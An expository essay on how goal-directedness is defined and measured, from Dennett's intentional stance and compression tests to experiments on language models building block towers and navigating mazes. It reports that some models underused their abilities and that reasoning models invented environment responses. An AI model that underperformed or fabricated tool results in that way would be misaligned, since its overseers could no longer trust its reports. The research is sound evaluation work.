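On any one task, the MEG score follows success, so a hungry mouse with a blocked nose scores no higher than one that doesn't care about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise MEG and similar measures for treating goal-directedness as task performance. They instead ask how fully a system uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

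GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

If a separate test shows that a mouse can smell which side the cheese is on only 80% of the time, and it goes to the correct side 80% of the time, its GD is 0.3/0.3, or 1. If its sense of smell is perfect, the same behaviour gives a GD of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. For a mouse that smells nothing, or for a stone, GD is 0/0, which is undefined.

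Everitt and colleagues applied this measure to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so a good estimate required several.

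To measure each model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then calculated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks using estimates that accurate. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If a model's estimates should let it reach 17 cm but it reaches only 16.5 cm, its GD is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

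In a second task, the models received the heights and had to plan two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers. In 20% of steps, the environment replaced the model's action with a random one, and in 20% it added a distracting passage from Wikipedia. A fourth task combined planning and building with noisy measurement.

Most models did not use their abilities fully. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though its output stated that it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. No model performed the third task perfectly, but these two still scored very highly on it because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o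 were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so they scored lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through and the model could choose whether to rebuild it. This is some evidence that the measure captures a stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers but did not bring it close to its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

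The method assumes that models try at least as hard in the separate tests as in the main tasks. If a model put little effort into estimating a single block, Everitt and colleagues would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also assumes that a model knows how to combine its abilities, since otherwise poor planning would look like poor motivation. They checked the models' written reasoning and found that it nearly always contained the right general approach, sometimes after a hint in the prompt.

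Alternatively, the models may have been pursuing a different goal. Developers may have trained them to give short answers or finish quickly, in which case taking few measurements might have been a sensible compromise. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish weak pursuit of one goal from full pursuit of two. The particular scores are also out of date, since developers have replaced these models with much more capable ones, and the researchers left out models trained for extended reasoning because those often invented the environment's responses.

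### Mistakes that fit the system's beliefs

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. A mouse that turns left because it mistakenly believes the cheese is there is still pursuing cheese. To account for this, Arghal and colleagues compared the moves that the language model GPT-OSS-20B made in a maze with the map they had decoded from its internal activity.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the decoded map at each step. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. The proportion was 88.4% in mazes with few walls and 37.4% in the densest. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain many of the failures better than a lack of goal-directedness does.

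Some of these matches would occur by chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would look sensible even on a map with the goal in a random place. The decoded maps were also too blurred to be an exact record of beliefs. Across all maze sizes, the model's moves fitted the real maze at least as well as they fitted the single most likely decoded one.

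Other results also suggest that the model was pursuing the marked square. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, did not significantly change performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which also suggests a bias towards keys.

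Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a system's goal can be identified from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that many different arrangements of weights can achieve the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect the same goal to be identifiable in the same way in every network, but the failure of one kind of classifier does not rule out that a particular network represents its goal internally.

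Decoding a map from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues copied internal activity into another run from one in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They describe the causal link between the model's representations and its behaviour as an open problem.

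*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar intervention to study sub-goals. It targets 250 attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Disabling this group had changed behaviour more than disabling a smaller one. The researchers copied part of these heads' activity from one run into another and let the model continue. A second language model then classified whether the first had pursued the sub-goal the researchers predicted, its original one, a mixture of the two or neither. Only a complete switch to the predicted sub-goal counted as a success. This is a stricter test than decoding, because the predicted sub-goal has to appear in the model's later behaviour.

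## Whether the goal is in the system or in the description

Experiments like these look for a goal inside a system, but a goal could be only a convenient way of describing what the system does. The triviality argument, discussed earlier with the compressed policy, gives a reason to suspect this. Every system maximises some utility function, such as one that is 1 for exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else, so finding a function that fits is no evidence of a goal.

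A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome makes every system optimal, because all behaviour is then equally good. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) restate this classical result in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* and add that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

Nobody takes such goals seriously, but explaining what is wrong with them is harder. One answer is that they are useless for prediction, because we have to see what the rock does before we can write its goal down.

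### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes prediction the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. It distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the makeup and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them.

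The intentional stance works on people and most other mammals, and Dennett thinks it works on much else. We can predict that a clam will keep its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, or that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. An electrician once told him that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. In his view, the predictions succeed or fail objectively, but only someone who adopts the stance can see the pattern behind them.

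In a passage quoted by Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett says that a Martian who could calculate the path of every particle, but did not use the intentional stance, would find people's successful predictions inexplicable. Patterns of belief and desire persist across physical variations that might as well be random. A mouse may slip, or go round a chair, and still end up at the cheese. The Martian could calculate each path but would not see why such different paths end in the same place.

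The same is true of a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the bowl's side. To justify calling the ball goal-directed or not, we need to measure how much attributing a goal to it helps us describe its behavior.

### The price of a goal

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone can find that description. He illustrates this with six pictures of 900 black or white dots each. The same program made them all by printing five black bars and adding different amounts of random noise. Transmitting any of the pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. In the noisiest picture, there are so many exceptions that mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description.

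Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful points. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost is just as well defined, but useless. The goals in the triviality argument are similarly well defined but useless.

By this test, a goal counts if stating it and then using it to describe the behaviour takes fewer bits than describing the behaviour without it. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right 20 times and goes to the cheese 16 times. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. If we treat each move as a fair coin toss, each takes 1 bit and the whole record takes 20 bits. If we suppose that the mouse wants cheese and is 80% accurate, each correct move takes 0.322 bits and each wrong one takes 2.322 bits, so the record takes 16 × 0.322 + 4 × 2.322 = 14.4 bits. This is 5.6 bits shorter, so the goal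 counts only if stating it takes fewer than 5.6 bits.

The number of bits needed to state a goal depends on how many possible goals it is chosen from. Picking one from 32 equally likely goals takes 5 bits, slightly fewer than the goal saves. Picking one from 64 takes 6 bits, which is more than it saves. Counting these bits guards against lucky matches. A mouse moving at random has about a 1 in 170 chance of matching a given goal on at least 16 of 20 moves. But if an observer tries 64 unrelated goals on the same moves, the chance that at least one fits that well is nearly a third.

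With more data, we can afford a more expensive goal:

| How we describe the moves | 16 correct in 20 | 80 correct in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| As coin tosses | 20 bits | 100 bits |
| With the goal, if we know the mouse is 80% accurate | 14.4 bits | 72.2 bits |
| With the goal, if any accuracy is equally likely | 16.6 bits | 75.5 bits |

After 100 moves, the description of the goal can be up to 27.8 bits long, enough to pick it out of more than 200 million possible goals. The last row is fairer because it also counts the bits needed to describe the mouse's accuracy to someone who doesn't already know it. This reduces the savings to 3.4 and 24.5 bits.

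The test rules out goals that we tailor to the behaviour. Suppose a mouse wanders at random for 20 moves, and we say that its goal was to make exactly those moves in that order. This goal predicts every move and saves 20 bits, but specifying which of the 2²⁰ possible sequences was the goal also takes 20 bits, so we gain nothing.

### A plain rule that does as well

The rock is a harder case. If we check 20 times which of eight places it is in, listing its positions takes 60 bits. Saying that it wants to stay in the third place takes about 3 bits and gives all 20 positions, but we can do the same in no more bits by saying only that it stays there.

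The mouse example has the same problem. The rule "go to the side the cue indicates, 80% of the time" gives every move the same probability as the goal of eating cheese, so it also brings the record down to 14.4 bits. The rule takes no longer to state, either. With two cues and two moves, there are four exact rules: follow the cue, do the opposite, always go left and always go right. Picking one of them takes 2 bits, and so does picking one of four goals, such as eating cheese, avoiding it, being on the left and being on the right. This experiment therefore cannot show that the goal is a better description than the rule, however many times we repeat it.

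A goal is a more efficient description when it replaces many rules. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* considers an animal that seeks food in many ways in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all and only these behaviours, but they all fit the description that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Suppose we test the mouse in ten set-ups, each with a different cue and a different pair of moves, and it finds the cheese in all of them. Ten separate rules take 20 bits to state, while the goal of eating cheese takes 2 bits and only has to be stated once. This assumes that the mouse has learned what each cue means. If it has mistaken beliefs about some of them, the description has to include those as well.

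People are confident that the mouse in the simple experiment has a goal because they know that mice get food in many other ways. A thermostat has only one way of warming a room, and a single rule about its switch describes everything it does.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contest between goals and rules into a calculation. They define a device as a rule that gives the probability of each output from the system's past inputs and outputs. An agent has a goal and takes the best action for it, except on some proportion ε of steps. They average the probability of the observed behaviour over many devices, and separately over many agents, and start with even odds between the two. By Bayes' theorem,

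P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

Since a higher probability means a shorter code, this amounts to comparing the lengths of two descriptions.

They give three informal examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics gives the better description. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. Yet describing it as a rule would take a huge list of numbers, while the description that it wants to win is very short.

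Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation by steering a marker around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices could react only to the contents of the next square and the direction of the last move, which gave 24 combinations. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the four balloons. The table gives the length of each description in nats.

| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
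|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The roundabout route took 66 steps instead of 36, but the blue balloon was so hard to reach that a goal still explained the path better than a rule. For the path that changed direction, the result depended on what counted as an agent. The agent description takes 30.3 nats if agents can switch goals but 92.1 nats if they have to keep the same goal, and in the second case the device description is shorter.

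The calculation gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither the device description nor the agent description is good. Describing the steps as random choices among four directions takes 100 ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is shorter than both. The method shows only which of two explanations is better, and the result depends on what each explanation may include. The agent description might have done better for the marker that turned at walls if avoiding walls had been one of the possible goals.

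The same formulas show that the result for our mouse is sensitive to what we assume about devices. Suppose the cheese was on each side ten times and the mouse was right eight times out of ten on both sides. If the possible goals are eating cheese and avoiding it, this record has a probability of 1 in 101,745 under the agent hypothesis and 1 in 245,025 under the device hypothesis, so the odds are 2.4 to 1 that the mouse is an agent. The odds favor an agent only because devices may have a different accuracy for each cue, which spreads their probability more widely over the possible records. If we require devices to be equally accurate for both cues, the odds are even. And since an agent may take the wrong action on any proportion of steps, the calculation can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese and is usually right from one that wants to avoid it and is usually wrong.

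Ideally, Orseau and colleagues would consider every device that a computer program could imitate and give shorter programs more weight. But some of these programs work out the best way to reach the cheese and then take it, as an agent would. So however long we watch, the agent explanation can never beat the device explanation by more than the number of bits needed to write the planning part of such a program. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem but creates the opposite one. The penalty doesn't cover agents' planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice. They call the final probability subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

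### Goals and beliefs without a price

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) define the stance mathematically without comparing description lengths. They start from a system's policy, which specifies how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. An observer then attributes to the system an imaginary world that responds to its actions and sometimes sends a success signal, which the system may not receive. The attribution is permissible if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world. The imaginary world need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system believes as well as what it wants.

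*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full proof that every system has at least one permissible attribution, meaning one under which its policy is optimal. For example, if success is impossible in the attributed world, every policy is equally good, so the system's policy is optimal. An attribution under which the system's policy is the only optimal one exists exactly when the system never acts at random. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it, which means it can't be the only optimal policy. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine a world in which a single departure from it makes success impossible, so no other policy is optimal.

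This is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. A rock and a broken thermostat are deterministic, so each has a goal for which its behaviour is uniquely best, but the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has no such goal unless we also specify limits on what it can do. McGregor and colleagues note that a system with too little memory may do best by acting at random.

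McGregor and colleagues also show how closely beliefs and goals depend on each other. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step but can't tell whether it has. If it has succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it has failed, action B would bring its first. It should therefore always choose B. An observer who misunderstood the goal might conclude that the system believed it had failed, although the chance of failure was only 10%. They prove that one can treat such a system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, provided that each update assumes it has not yet succeeded.

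Their framework shows which attributions are consistent but not which are better, and they describe this as a crucial gap. Penalizing longer descriptions would help to fill it. A world in which any departure from the policy is fatal takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so an attribution that assumes such a world doesn't shorten the description.

### If its actions had different effects

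A short description can still be misleading. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be just the right size to block a pipe. If we say that the rock's goal is to block the pipe, we can predict where it will be tomorrow. The paper argues that tests based on compression can misclassify such accidents as goals, because they depend only on what a system actually does. It proposes asking instead whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

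The main example is a mouse on ice. It chooses left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese on 70% of trials. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, choosing right works on only 30% of trials, so a mouse that wants cheese should switch to left once it has learned about the change.

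The full test has three parts:

1. Change how one part of the world works, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system adopts a different policy.
2. To find out what the system wants for its own sake, stop an outcome from affecting anything else. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means.
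3. Stop the system's actions from affecting anything. If it was adapting because of their consequences, it should stop.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can make all the necessary changes in ways the agents can respond to.

The stone fails the test. If we chip the rim so that the wine can leak past the stone, the stone stays where it is. If we widen the neck, the stone falls into the bottle. But it would fall in the same way if the bottle had a hole in the bottom and no movement of the stone could keep the wine in, so by the third part of the test, its fall is not an attempt to keep the wine in.

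The thermostat also fails Kenton's test, which requires a system to adapt when the effect of its actions changes. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. The thermostat met our earlier working definition because it ran the heater for longer when someone opened a window, but an open window changes only the room's temperature, not the heater's effect on it.

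Kenton and colleagues point out that if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired it differently. The thermostat and its creation process, taken together, therefore pass the test. The same is true of most AI systems that learn from rewards. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy does not adapt. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

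A bacterium may be like the thermostat. If swimming and tumbling exchanged their effects, an individual bacterium would probably keep its old habits and starve, although natural selection might rewire its descendants. A mouse can learn within its own lifetime, but if it does not adapt to the new ice, the result is hard to interpret, because the mouse may not care about cheese or may not have noticed the change.

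MacDermott and colleagues object that the result also depends on how one writes the causal model. For the same mouse, Kenton's procedure finds an agent if the model has separate variables for how the mouse chooses and how the world responds, but not if the model omits them. They consider the two models essentially the same. They also prefer a graded measure, such as MEG, to a yes-or-no test. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model contains. If the model omits the cheese, for example, the procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

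### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that every test of agency depends on choices like these. They consider four conditions that philosophers and biologists have proposed for agency, and argue that an observer has to make a choice to apply each one.

1. *An agent has a boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or not. Similarly, if a program learns with a neural network, we could include the whole network in the agent or only its last few layers.
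2. *An agent is the source of its own actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But as Kenton and colleagues found, what a causal model identifies as an agent depends on which variables it contains.
3. *An agent has a goal.* Since every system fits some goal, we need another principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.
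4. *An agent adapts to pursue its goal.* A fixed policy produces different actions for different inputs, but the policy itself never changes. Whether it adapts depends on which kind of change we count.

Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a proof and a precise definition of frames for later work.

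The fourth premise is convincing, because a thermostat adapts under the working definition but not under Kenton's test, and both are reasonable. The first is weaker because, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge, one could say that different boundaries pick out different systems. Samengo would reply that the choice of boundary can decide whether there seems to be a goal at all. The third premise repeats the triviality argument, so it is somewhat weaker if short descriptions give us a good reason to prefer some goals to others. And even if all four conditions depend on the frame for most systems, some systems, possibly including the stone in the bottle, might fail in every sensible frame.

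Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a choice need not be arbitrary. Velocity depends on a reference frame too. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre a second in a train travelling at 30 metres a second, her speed is 1 metre a second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are objectively correct. Similarly, the thermostat fails Kenton's test when considered alone but passes when considered together with its designers. Two people who disagree about whether it is an agent may just have different frames in mind, in which case they can settle the disagreement by stating them.

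This comparison has limits. We can convert a velocity from one frame to another, and some quantities, such as how fast two passengers in the train approach each other, are the same in both, but nobody has a general rule for converting judgements about agency. Frames for agency can also be better or worse than one another, unlike the train and the ground. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could develop Dennett's stance into a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. To compare frames fairly, an observer would have to fix each one before looking at the behaviour it is supposed to predict, because otherwise they could always include a goal that fits.

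### Looking for the goal inside

Perhaps we could avoid some of these choices by finding the goal itself. Dennett reports that some philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, think that if our beliefs form a pattern, it must be a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett himself thinks the pattern is in observable behaviour.

One argument for looking inside the system is that behaviour alone gives us little reason to trust predictions in new circumstances. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues this in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). If being an agent just means being predictable from the intentional stance, Shah asks why an AI system that has been predictable so far should remain so in a situation where we predict it will cause human extinction, since nobody has observed it in one. He thinks we need other evidence, such as how the system works or what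 kinds of behaviour training tends to produce. In reply, jbkjr suggests requiring that a description in terms of goals also work in new circumstances. Knowing the mechanism would then help explain why the description works, but would not replace the stance as an account of what an agent is. Shah agreed with this reply.

Structure may also distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same choices. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that there are seven biscuits in a jar but does not believe that the square of their number is 49. Both claims are true in exactly the same circumstances, so to tell the beliefs apart we would have to know how the person processes information. Knowing this could also explain why some answers take longer or contain more mistakes.

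A goal inside a system might be a part that we can change to make the system pursue a different outcome equally well. The thermostat's dial is such a part. If we turn it from 20 degrees to 18, the thermostat keeps the room at 18 just as well. The ball in the bowl has no such part, since we would have to tilt or reshape the bowl to make the ball end up elsewhere. By this standard, the thermostat's goal is inside it, even though the thermostat fails Kenton's test because it can't find a new way of achieving that goal.

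The internal activity of brains and neural networks is not labelled with goals, so one method is to train a classifier to recognise them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a study that did this with systems trained on either sparse or frequent rewards, treating sparse rewards as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifier learns from examples, so someone must first decide which systems to count as goal-directed and how finely to distinguish their goals.

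Even if we find a part that works like a dial, its structure alone does not tell us what it is for. We know the thermostat's dial sets a temperature because we have seen what happens to the room when someone turns it, or because we know how it connects to the sensor and the heater. The same dial could set the volume if we wired it into a radio.
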